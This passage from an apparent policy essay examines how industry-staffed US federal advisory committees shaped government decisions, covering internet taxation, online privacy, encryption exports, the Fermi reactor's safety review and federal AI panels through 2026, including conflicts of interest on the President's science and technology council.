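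That distinction mattered little to the plan's supporters in Congress. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *The Report of the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce* (2000), committee chairman Tom Bliley praised the plan and suggested that complaints about the vote hid "an agenda to tax the Internet". Representative Anna Eshoo objected that the commission had been too divided to meet the standard Congress had set, and Representative Edward Markey asked which other taxes would have to rise.

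Congress enacted only part of the plan. In 2001 it extended the moratorium for two years instead of five and left out the list of exceptions for sellers. It made the ban on taxing internet access permanent in 2016. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* that states could require sellers with no physical presence in the state to collect sales tax, which was closer to what the mayors had wanted.

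The 11-vote plan differed little from what the members' companies wanted, and there was no agreed independent estimate of its cost. Jones wrote that the ban on taxing digital goods and their counterparts would cost four states more than $1 billion a year. A study in the hearing record found that the internet had not significantly reduced state and local revenue in 1998. But online sales were still less than 1 percent of retail sales at the end of 1999, so the study could not show how their growth would affect revenue.

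### Options for online privacy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) committee's charter called for options, with the costs and benefits of each, and the FTC did not require its advisers to agree. In early 2000 it gave the 40 members less than four months to consider how much of their own data customers of commercial websites should be able to see, and how well companies should protect it. About 24 members worked for companies or trade associations, including Microsoft, Disney and the advertising company DoubleClick. Four came from universities and four from consumer or privacy groups.

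Members disagreed most about access. The FTC Advisory Committee on Online Access and Security's *Final Report* (2000) described four possible rules:

- **Total access:** customers could see everything a website held about them.
- **Default access:** they could see whatever the company could retrieve in the ordinary course of business.
- **Case by case:** access would depend on the industry, the type of data and its use, with no presumption either way.
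- **Access for correction:** customers could see only data that a company used to grant or deny an important benefit, such as credit, and only if the gain in accuracy justified the cost.

The list showed the FTC where companies and privacy advocates disagreed, but it could make a weak option look as respectable as a strong one. Robert Gellman, an independent privacy consultant, wrote in *Comments of Robert Gellman on the May 8, 2000 Draft Report* that the case-by-case approach was "completely without standards or clear purpose" (Gellman, 2000).

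On security, the committee set out five options, with the arguments for and against each. It then recommended, with the support of the great majority of members, that every commercial website have a security program that was "appropriate to the circumstances" and included specified elements, such as risk assessments and staff training. This would cost many members' companies money, though some members worked for businesses that sold security services. The phrase "appropriate to the circumstances" also left a lot of room for argument.

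A week later, the FTC asked Congress for a privacy law. In 1999 the agency had recommended giving self-regulation more time, but it changed its mind, mainly because of its own survey of websites. In a random sample of busy sites that collected personal information, only 20 percent had at least partly adopted all four of the practices it wanted: notice, choice, access and security. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to issue the agency's report, *Privacy Online* (2000).

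The advisers had warned that nobody could judge a site's security by checking whether it had posted a security notice. The survey still gave sites credit for such notices. The FTC acknowledged that a notice did not prove a site was secure, but argued that customers needed one to make an informed choice.

The proposed law would have required "reasonable" access and security, and a later rule would have defined those terms using the committee's options. This let the FTC use what companies knew without letting them decide whether there should be a law. Congress did not pass the proposal, so no one can say how well the rules would have worked. The FTC's decision to propose a law does not show that it rejected its advisers' views, because the committee had not been asked whether to legislate.

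### Encryption exports

Industry's advice can also be self-interested and right. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has nearly five sextillion times as many possibilities as a 56-bit key. By 1999 American companies could sell 56-bit products widely abroad, but most 128-bit products only to certain customers, such as banks and hospitals in 46 countries.

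The President's Export Council, which advised the president on trade, had a subcommittee on encryption with nearly 40 members. They included exporters, manufacturers, privacy advocates and law enforcement officials. The subcommittee's working groups brought their recommendations to the full subcommittee for a decision (President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, *President's Export Council advisors consider Encryption Policy*, 1998). The chairman in 1999, William Crowell, headed Cylink, which sold encryption products.

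That July the subcommittee recommended allowing exports of mass-market products with 128-bit keys, dropping license requirements for trusted countries, and ending many reporting requirements. Companies wanted much the same thing. In May the trade association CCIA (1999) had told Congress that the controls put American businesses at a disadvantage.

But the case for looser controls went beyond helping exporters. Strong encryption protected customers' payments and private messages, and the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption pointed out that earlier reforms had neglected individuals. It also argued that the controls could not keep the technology from foreigners. Its *PECSENC Report* (1999) reported that Canada and Britain planned to keep allowing 128-bit exports, and that China, Israel and South Africa made strong products outside the main international agreement on export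 controls.

The government saw a greater danger. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) warned that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their plans. It added that few countries could make highly sophisticated products and that most of those shared American concerns. The two sides therefore disagreed about how easily a foreign buyer could get equally good encryption elsewhere, which someone could have checked. However, a 1996 presidential order had said that officials could not disclose the facts about foreign availability without revealing classified information.

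On September 16, 1999, the administration announced that companies could sell encryption products after a one-time technical review. It simplified the reporting requirements instead of abolishing them and kept a process for reviewing sales to foreign governments and militaries. The subcommittee may have influenced the details, but Vice President Gore had already said the administration would consider loosening the rules further. Three House committees had also approved a bill that would loosen them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

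The advice matched what exporters wanted. But privacy advocates with no commercial interest also favored strong encryption, while law enforcement agencies had good reason to worry about it. The policy's overall effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the thefts that encryption prevented or the crimes it concealed. The best reason to think the subcommittee was right is that criminals could avoid the controls by using foreign products, so the controls would have mainly burdened American companies and their law-abiding customers.

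### Why the television committee could agree

The television committee seems to have had two advantages. Its contestants wanted to beat one another, and a laboratory could test many of their claims. Rivalry alone was not enough for the tax commission, where governors and companies understood their differences but still could not agree. The telephone security group might not have gained much from testing alone, because although engineers could check whether a carrier's filters worked, no company in the group stood to win a contract by exposing another's weak defenses.

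The television committee's own record allows a better comparison, because the committee dealt with different kinds of questions under the same chairman and with many of the same people. It rejected analog transmission after the tests produced a clear result. When the tests showed advantages in both kinds of scanning, it kept both, and the dispute went to the FCC. The tests did not cover the value of the second channels, which was left to politics.

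Measurement was not always necessary for agreement, though. The FTC's advisers had no agreed way to measure security, but most of them supported a common standard. Members could agree more easily when they had something to lose from the same problem. A data breach can hurt a company as well as its customers, whereas giving customers access to their files mainly costs the company money.

The consequences of failure also differed. Without a standard, the television contestants could not collect license fees on their systems, and the merger gave them a way to divide the income. The businesses on the tax commission had less reason to compromise, because if the talks failed, online sellers would still not have to collect sales tax in states where they had no physical presence.

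## When government follows the advice and when it does not: nuclear power

The FCC adopted nearly everything its television committee recommended, but Congress enacted only part of the internet tax plan. Both were free to choose, because a federal advisory committee's advice has no legal force. Officials are most likely to act on advice that fits what they already want. When it doesn't fit, its influence depends a lot on whether outsiders can read it and whether officials have to explain why they rejected it.

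In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) received unwelcome advice about a nuclear reactor planned for Michigan, and did not intend to publish it. The advice came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that still reviews reactors. Its members served as technical experts, though some worked for companies. The three who studied the Michigan reactor most closely were a Harvard professor, a chemical engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Donald Rogers of the Allied Chemical and Dye Corporation.

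### A new kind of reactor near Detroit

In 1954 Congress made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, as Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom*. The agency wanted private companies to try out different reactor designs. One of the most ambitious proposals came from the Power Reactor Development Company, led by Walker Cisler, which planned to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, between Detroit and Toledo. A breeder produces new nuclear fuel as it runs. This one would use liquid sodium as coolant, and it was later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

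The safeguards committee first looked at the plans in June 1955. Members thought the site had several advantages but warned that the company's safety assumptions had "not been established experimentally". *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes what followed. The AEC's successor sponsored the book, but Mazuzan and Walker say it placed no restrictions on them.

That November, part of the core melted during an experiment at the AEC's small test breeder in Idaho. Scientists were studying how the reactor behaved as it heated up. In a safe design, the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises, so the reactor partly regulates itself, but under some conditions the reaction in the Idaho reactor sped up. The scientists had deliberately reduced the flow of coolant. When it was time to shut the reactor down, the operator misunderstood a signal and used the slower of two methods.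 The chief scientist hit the faster control, but not in time to prevent the damage. The incident took about two seconds and was later traced to fuel rods that had bent in the heat.

The company applied for a construction permit in January 1956, and the safeguards committee sent the AEC its opinion on June 6. Members had seen nothing to show that the reactor would be unsafe, but wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure it could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. They wanted proof that the chain reaction would not speed up as the reactor heated, and evidence that the containment could withstand a meltdown. They also wanted the AEC to work harder on a larger test breeder, the only planned reactor similar enough to the company's to provide useful operating experience in advance. The AEC did not expect to finish it until 1959, about when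 Cisler hoped to start his own.

All the members agreed to this letter, but it was a compromise. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor, belonged to a more optimistic minority who thought research would probably settle the specific questions. Some of his colleagues wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the research found. In a later letter, Brooks gave what he considered the one serious safety argument against a license. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, many of them involving "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. A prototype might reveal problems that engineers had not thought to test for in experiments.

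Brooks did not say whether the AEC should issue the permit. He thought the committee's duty was to take the most cautious view of the danger. The AEC could then decide how much risk to accept, given the project's national importance.

### How the letter got out

AEC chairman Lewis Strauss favored developing nuclear power through private industry. On June 28, while defending that policy before a House subcommittee, he mentioned that he planned to attend the company's groundbreaking on August 8, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction.

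The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safeguards committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee, trying to win back research money it had cut from the AEC's budget request. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson about the conclusions. Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress. By Anderson's account, Murray feared the AEC would ignore the warning.

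Anderson asked for the full letter. AEC officials worried that releasing it would set a precedent and that readers would misunderstand it without knowing about the discussions around it. They also argued that advisers would lose their independence if their advice became public while a decision was pending. On July 13 they sent Anderson a copy but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential". The Joint Committee sent it back. The AEC also refused to give a copy to Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, whose state would bear much of the risk.

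The argument for confidentiality had some merit, since advisers may speak more frankly in private and this committee had often worked out its objections with AEC staff before a decision. But confidentiality also made it easy for an agency with a stake in the project to act as though its experts had no serious doubts. Cisler had chosen the groundbreaking date more than a month before the committee met.

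### The permit

The AEC's staff agreed with the committee's main point, that nobody could yet be sure the reactor would be safe at Lagoona Beach, but thought the company and the AEC could solve the problems before startup. They doubted that research could ever rule out a meltdown, and concluded that the containment would hold in the worst accident they considered credible. Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, told the commissioners that everyone agreed on the known problems and differed only in how optimistic they were about solving them.

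On August 1 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to issue a construction permit, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before it received a license to operate. Murray voted no, after the safeguards committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, confirmed that his views had not changed since June. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the agency was doing something "that we ordinarily would not do", because it normally wanted reasonable assurance of safety before construction began. He thought waiting might delay an important program.

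A week later, McCullough told his colleagues that "the Commission has not gone against the advice of the Committee", because the AEC had tied the project to further research. The committee had never told the agency to refuse a permit. The company had also amended its application in July, promising many of the tests the committee wanted. The AEC therefore followed much of the committee's advice about research but let construction start before the results were in.

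A conditional permit, however, could make it harder for the AEC to say no later. The company had already spent $8 million by June 1956 and would have far more to lose once the reactor was finished. The AEC would then be judging the safety of a plant whose failure would embarrass the agency as well.

The publicity changed how the AEC presented its decision more than the decision itself. Vance insisted that the permit and the press release include the word "conditional" because newspapers and members of Congress had questioned the reactor's safety. Murray asked the agency to disclose that the vote had not been unanimous, but the other three commissioners refused.

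### What Congress changed

Anderson accused the AEC of holding "star chamber" proceedings. On August 31, three labor unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the agency to suspend the permit and hold a public hearing. Their leaders said they wanted to protect the public, but they also had a political motive. Unions and many Democrats wanted the government to build reactors itself, and the House had narrowly defeated a bill to do so shortly before the AEC issued the permit. One union official told Walter Reuther, the head of the autoworkers' union, that the case could show Strauss was willing to relax safety requirements to prove a point about private enterprise.

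The unions' mixed motives help explain why the safeguards committee's letter had such an effect in Washington, though they do not make the committee's concerns any less serious. The AEC had issued two earlier construction permits by the same private procedure without any uproar, although both were for a more familiar type of reactor. This time, people who already opposed the agency's policy could use the committee's advice.

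In 1957 Congress required the AEC to adopt formal procedures to make licensing more open. It also made the safeguards committee permanent by law and its reports on reactor applications public. The AEC could still reject the committee's advice, but no longer in secret. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit the unions had challenged.

### When the government followed the advice

By October 1962 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had dropped its earlier reservations, citing years of research in its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) to the AEC. Fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union had been running for some time, as had the Idaho test breeder with two new cores. The committee supported operation at up to one megawatt of heat, out of a planned 200, and in November 1964 it approved the full 200.

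On October 5, 1966, some of the fuel in the Enrico Fermi 1 reactor melted. The company was still preparing to restart it more than three years later, when the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the repairs in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). The repairs included guards at the coolant inlets to part of the core, which suggests something had blocked the flow. The committee agreed that the reactor could run again at full power for a series of tests, but said longer use with a different type of fuel might call for a broader review.

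The accident is weak evidence that the committee was right in 1956. The committee had since withdrawn its objections, and the reactor was operating with its approval when the fuel melted. The accident also seems to have had little to do with the bent fuel rods and unstable reactions that had worried members most. It was closer to the kind of surprise Brooks had described, in which a small design detail causes serious trouble, but a prototype might not have exposed the problem unless it had shared that detail.

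The four questions therefore have different answers for the 1956 and 1964 advice. The 1956 advice was inconvenient for the company, the AEC's own staff agreed with the facts behind it, and the agency acted on part of it. The 1964 advice was what the company wanted, and it followed a great deal of new research. The company ran the reactor as the committee had said it could, and had an accident within two years. Both pieces of advice seem reasonable given what members knew, although the 1964 approval looks foolish if judged only by its result. The case also shows that outside experts can miss a danger even after years of research.

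The case also shows why it matters what officials ask a committee to decide. The safeguards committee could estimate how much anyone knew about the reactor, but it had no special authority to say how much danger people in Detroit and Toledo should accept for the sake of developing nuclear power. Brooks thought the AEC should make that choice, but the AEC was promoting the technology, and the people who lived nearby had no say until after the agency had issued the permit.

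### The 2025 order

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor safety when Congress abolished the AEC in the 1970s. The safeguards committee now advises the NRC, which appoints its members. It reports directly to the commissioners instead of the NRC staff. Over the years the NRC gave the committee many duties beyond those in the law.

Some supporters of new reactors thought the committee had taken on too much. In March 2023 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which campaigns for faster licensing of advanced designs, urged the NRC to direct the committee to focus on new and safety-significant issues. It also suggested combining meetings that covered the same topics.

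President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, when he ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law required and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that were "truly novel" or noteworthy. *Executive Order 14300* (Federal Register, 2025) also required the NRC to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and one year for deciding whether an existing one could keep running.

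The order's resemblance to the alliance's proposal does not show that the alliance influenced it. The administration wanted faster approvals anyway, and a proposal to narrow the committee's reviews suited that goal. In its 1956 letter, by contrast, the safeguards committee asked for more time when the agency wanted to move quickly.

Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, told E&E News that he was concerned about the "intrusion on the historic independence of the agency" (*Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*). Senator Edward Markey, a longtime critic of nuclear power, said the NRC could not maintain its commitment to safety if it lost staff and expertise.

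The NRC published its new rule for the committee on November 17, 2026. The agency had listed the rule in March as a "rescission" of the committee's functions, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, but dropped that word from the final title. The rule will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17. As a fallback, the NRC published an identical proposal at the same time. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) said this shortcut would let the change through with less scrutiny than usual.

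The most detailed account of the rule comes from an investment newsletter that welcomes it. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, lists these changes:

- The committee will no longer automatically review applications to extend the licenses of existing plants, although the NRC may still ask for its opinion.
- It will stop reviewing the agency's whole safety research program every three years.
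- It will need the NRC's approval to begin a general safety study of its own.
- The NRC will no longer have to respond within 90 days when the committee recommends a new rule.
- Its reviews will not cover subjects such as plant security and emergency planning outside the site.

The license reviews that Gayed calls a bottleneck seem to have taken little work. The NRC estimates that ending them would save 87.5 hours and $23,000 in travel for each renewal. For the 85 renewals the agency expects, that comes to about 7,400 hours and just under $2 million. Dropping the research reviews would save almost ten times as many hours. But waiting for a committee meeting can delay a decision, so the hours alone are not enough to judge whether the reviews were worth having.

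Committee chairman Greg Halnon supported the rule, saying it reflected the committee's mission of giving expert advice on advanced reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh said it would focus members' expertise "where it matters most". There is a sensible case for this, since a committee of part-time experts can do more good by studying an untested design than by checking another renewal for a plant the staff know well.

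Under the new rule, the committee could still have reviewed the Fermi reactor, which was certainly novel and needed a construction permit. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page still lists reviews of new reactors and proposed safety standards among the committee's statutory duties. The greater risk is in reactors that seem familiar, because someone has to decide in advance which issues are novel, and Brooks argued that engineers often fail to see which details will matter. He thought his warning applied to all the new commercial reactors of his day, even though the breeder had drawn the attention.

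The loss of the 90-day deadline may also matter more than the hours saved. Unlike most agencies, the NRC had to answer when this committee recommended a new rule, which at least forced officials to put their reasons on record. And because the committee could choose its own subjects, it could raise a problem the agency would have preferred to leave alone. If the rule takes effect, members can still publish unwelcome opinions about new reactors, but on many other subjects they will have to wait for the NRC to ask.

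The committee has continued to comment on the agency's other changes. In a 2026 letter posted by the NRC, members discussed a proposal to base the study of a reactor's site partly on how much radiation an accident could release. In September, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked Nieh what part the advisory committee had played in each of 27 rules the NRC was writing under Trump's order. It also questioned whether the agency had considered how making so many changes at once would affect safety.

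## Federal AI panels from 2018 to 2026

Federal AI panels have had much less time to build a record than the reactor safeguards committee, which has been reviewing designs for about seventy years. Congress made the first AI panel temporary, and the government closed two others within months of asking them for advice on AI.

### The security commission and its records

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the United States could stay ahead in AI. Leaders of congressional committees chose twelve of its fifteen members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the rest. The chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who later joined the biotechnology commission. Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google were also members, and all four held senior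 jobs at those companies. The rest included investors, scientists and former officials. Counting Schmidt, the big technology companies had a third of the seats.

The commission worked mostly in private, and the privacy group EPIC sued it in 2019. The government argued that the commission could not be both an agency, with records open under the Freedom of Information Act, and an advisory committee under FACA. Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington ruled that it was both. He issued the FACA ruling in June 2020, after the commission had published its first recommendations and nine months before its final report. The commission held public meetings from then on.

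The law that created the commission treated its members as federal employees, but the public could not see what they owned. In 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI startups while chairing the commission, and that venture funds he backed had made dozens more such investments. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule, but readers of the commission's reports had no way of knowing that its chairman was investing in the industry it wanted the government to support.

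In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the government to double its spending on civilian AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also called for subsidies for chip factories and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China. More research money would help companies that sold computing power, including several that employed commissioners. The cost of the export controls would fall mainly on equipment makers, which had no seat on the commission.

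The commission had the most success with advice that powerful people already agreed with. Congress approved large subsidies for chip factories in 2022, but the commission deserves only part of the credit, because members of Congress had introduced a bill for them in 2020, before its final report. The Biden administration tightened the export controls in October 2022. Research spending never came close to the commission's target.

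### Three panels with little time

The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress also created, had a wider mix of members. In April 2022 the Commerce Department named 27 people from companies such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, as well as universities, nonprofit groups and the AFL-CIO labor federation. In its first annual report, in May 2023, the committee encouraged agencies and companies to use NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published that January. Many did, but they might well have done so anyway, since the framework was already available.

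The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board was much closer to an industry-staffed committee. Thirteen of its 22 original members, named in April 2024, ran companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, along with the heads of an airline and an oil company. Civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials held most of the other seats. President Biden had ordered the department to set up the board under a law that lets the secretary exempt a committee from FACA.

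The board helped the department write one framework, which appeared in November 2024. The framework was voluntary and divided responsibility for the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Two months later the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including this board, so there was little time to find out whether companies would follow the framework.

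A panel at GSA had even less time. Its 20 members began studying the responsible use of AI in government around October 2024, according to The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order*. On February 25, 2025, GSA told them by email that it had ended the committee, citing only the president's order to reduce the bureaucracy. One former member, an expert in AI governance, suspected that the administration wanted to rewrite federal purchasing rules and that it expected the panel's recommendations to get in the way. The panel had held only preliminary meetings on AI, so there is no advice to assess.

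### Who sits on the president's council

President Trump re-created the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) three days after he returned to office. His order, published in the Federal Register (2025), allows up to 24 members, who serve without pay. It calls for outside members with "diverse perspectives and expertise". The council may set up subcommittees and technical groups. The Energy Department funds and staffs it.

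For more than a year the council had no outside members. In February 2026 a letter from Representative Foushee's office (2026) pressed its two co-chairs for transparency about it. The White House announced the first 13 members on March 25. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists their jobs, which fall into these groups:

- **Social media and search:** Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin.
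- **Chips:** Huang of Nvidia and Su of AMD.
- **Computers and cloud services:** Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies.
- **Nuclear power:** Jacob DeWitte of the reactor company Oklo and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems.
- **Investment and startups:** Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Coinbase co-founder Fred Ehrsam and the agricultural technology entrepreneur David Friedberg.
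- **Universities:** the physicist John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

The co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and the venture capitalist David Sacks.

Earlier councils had a very different membership. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists and only two were chief executives. Companies usually sent their heads of research or chief technology officers, who knew the science and had less responsibility for the share price. The White House said in March that it would appoint more members "in the near future", and these could include more scientists.

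Members' interests in AI go beyond the companies that build models. R&D World (2026) concluded that all 13 had a financial stake in the technology and put the combined wealth of the five richest at $874 billion. DeWitte, for example, runs a nuclear company but has linked its success to AI's need for electricity, according to *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government. The group predicted that the council would favor policies that raise its members' profits. It based this prediction on their holdings, since it had no advice from the council to examine.

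The members' companies compete with one another. Nvidia and AMD sell rival chips, and Google and Meta sell rival AI products. Ajit Pai cited such rivalries to defend the FCC's security council, but they are less reassuring when companies also depend on one another. Dell Technologies, for example, sold $30 billion of AI servers in its 2026 fiscal year and works with Nvidia to supply them. Competitors might disagree about which chips the government should buy but agree that it should make data centers easier to build.

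The Energy Department is an awkward choice to administer such a council because it is a customer of several members' companies. Dell and Nvidia won a contract for one of its supercomputers in 2025, and Nvidia and Oracle are to build another. Under Trump's order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright performs most of the president's duties under FACA for the council, which makes him responsible for its compliance. Before he joined the government, Wright sat on the board of Oklo, another member's company.

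### What the members must disclose

The order does not settle whether the outside members are special government employees or representatives. It describes them as "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government", but the Office of Government Ethics told agencies in 2004 that the word "representative" in the law creating a committee did not determine its members' status.

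The difference could be large for members this wealthy. If Huang were a special government employee, he would have to step aside or get a waiver when the council discussed new rules for AI chip makers, because he owns billions of dollars of Nvidia stock. As a representative of the chip industry, he could advise on the same rules without disclosing anything.

The difference would matter much less if the council kept to a general strategy for American leadership in AI.

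### Sacks's waivers

Sacks's waivers have attracted the most attention, and the government issued them for an earlier job. He became Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 while remaining a partner in his firm, Craft Ventures. He was a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of work a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out that the administration had been in office for 167 business days by mid-September, but acknowledged that it was unclear how many of those days Sacks had worked.

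White House counsel David Warrington signed a waiver for Sacks on March 5, 2025. The Lever, an investigative news outlet, reported that the waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. Under those terms, Sacks could work on policy for the whole industry but not on a decision about one company. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee shows that Warrington used the test for ordinary federal employees, which is stricter than the one for advisory committee members.

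The White House said Sacks and his firm had disposed of about $200 million in cryptocurrency assets. In June 2025 it posted a memo saying he was also selling his stakes in leading AI companies such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Axios (2025).

David Sacks and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to the NPR report *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (Michigan Public, 2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, said he had received "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". She thought they lacked the objective analysis needed to show that his work would benefit the public.

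Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money, because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

The sales removed some of Sacks's most obvious conflicts, since those companies were among the ones with the most at stake in AI policy. The figure of 400 may also exaggerate his remaining conflicts, because it counts investments without showing their value, and many software companies had some tie to AI by 2025. But the ethics office's approval is less reassuring than Sacks suggested, because Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver.

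Sacks's government job ended in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* had quoted a White House adviser who said Sacks would keep his AI duties, but by May reporters were calling him the former AI czar. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as stepping back from daily work.

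Trump's order gives one co-chair's seat to the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the Federal Register's notes on the order list no amendment. It is therefore unclear what legal basis Sacks had for staying on as co-chair after giving up the adviser's job. It is also unclear whether waivers written for a White House job would cover his work on the council. If he is now a special government employee on an advisory committee, he may need new ones.

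Sacks could raise concerns with Trump outside council meetings. POLITICO reported that Trump abruptly postponed an executive order on AI on May 21 after Sacks raised the industry's concerns about it (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). Some technology companies had complained about the order. Trump may have had other reasons for the delay, but the episode suggests that Sacks had more influence speaking to the president than he was likely to have through a published report.

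### The report on AI risk and the canceled meeting

The council received a substantial assignment in the fall. On October 15 a new White House task force on AI agreed to commission a report from it on three kinds of risk, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
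- "model control and accountability".

The council's members know a lot about some of these subjects. Google and Oracle defend very large computer networks, and Meta and Google build advanced models. But none of the first 13 members is known mainly for work on biosecurity. The council could appoint a technical group to fill the gap, and that group might do most of the drafting, probably in private.

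A month before the task force asked for the report, Sacks had also told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* took its headline from his views. He may turn out to be right, but a council he co-chairs will have trouble persuading doubters if it reaches the same conclusion.

The council, which was due to advise the task force, was scheduled to meet on Friday, November 6, three days after the midterm elections. The Energy Department canceled the meeting. Its website briefly listed November 13 as the new date, but the department then retracted that date by email, according to *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026).

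The department did not publicly explain the cancellation. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, linked it to the elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign marked by public anger about AI and data centers. A televised gathering of technology billionaires would have been badly timed, and technology stocks were falling that week as investors worried about new regulation. But the only evidence for a political motive is the timing. The members may have had trouble finding a date, or the work may not have been ready. The retraction of the second date makes a scheduling clash on November 6 a less likely explanation, but it fits the others.

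The four questions can't be applied until there is a report. Its advice on controlling models will be the most revealing part, because Meta and Google would bear much of the cost of any binding rule. A recommendation for mandatory outside testing would go against what most developers presumably want. If the report recommends voluntary testing, which would presumably suit them better, readers will need to know what independent researchers thought of it.

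### The September accord

Some council members had easier ways to reach the government. According to the Revolving Door Project's account of a podcast interview, Huang said administration officials were "always available" when he called. On September 29, 2026, Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House. *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Zuckerberg, Musk, Amodei and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos among the guests. That day Trump and the companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety.

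*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the accord to a conversation Zuckerberg took part in. A source told Semafor that he had started thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. The source was unnamed and may have wanted Zuckerberg to get the credit. Even if the idea was his, other people may have written most of the terms. If the account is right, the accord went from an executive's idea to a presidential signing in less than two weeks, while the telephone security group took nine months to finish its report.

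The accord relies on companies to police themselves. Reuters reported that the White House announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

According to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards could be as effective as traditional regulation because they have serious consequences under securities law. A company that hid a bad audit from its investors, for instance, might be sued. But securities law protects investors, whose interests may differ from those of people harmed by a company's model. A risk that threatened many outsiders but was unlikely to affect the company's value might get little attention.

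The four questions are still useful for assessing the accord, even though an advisory committee did not produce it. The companies agreed to pay for auditors and safety teams, a real but small cost for businesses of their size. They also avoided binding rules for now, so the accord did not clearly depart from what they wanted. Its short history left independent experts little time to comment before the signing. The government adopted it at once, and the December deadlines show that officials are following up.

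It is too early to say how the accord will turn out, but it comes with audits, unlike the FCC council's advice on telephone security. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors check and who sees the results. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Unless the auditors wait for those standards, each company could have a large say in how its auditor judges it.

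### A task force of officials

On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the task force that later asked PCAST for its report. The other members named that day were Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

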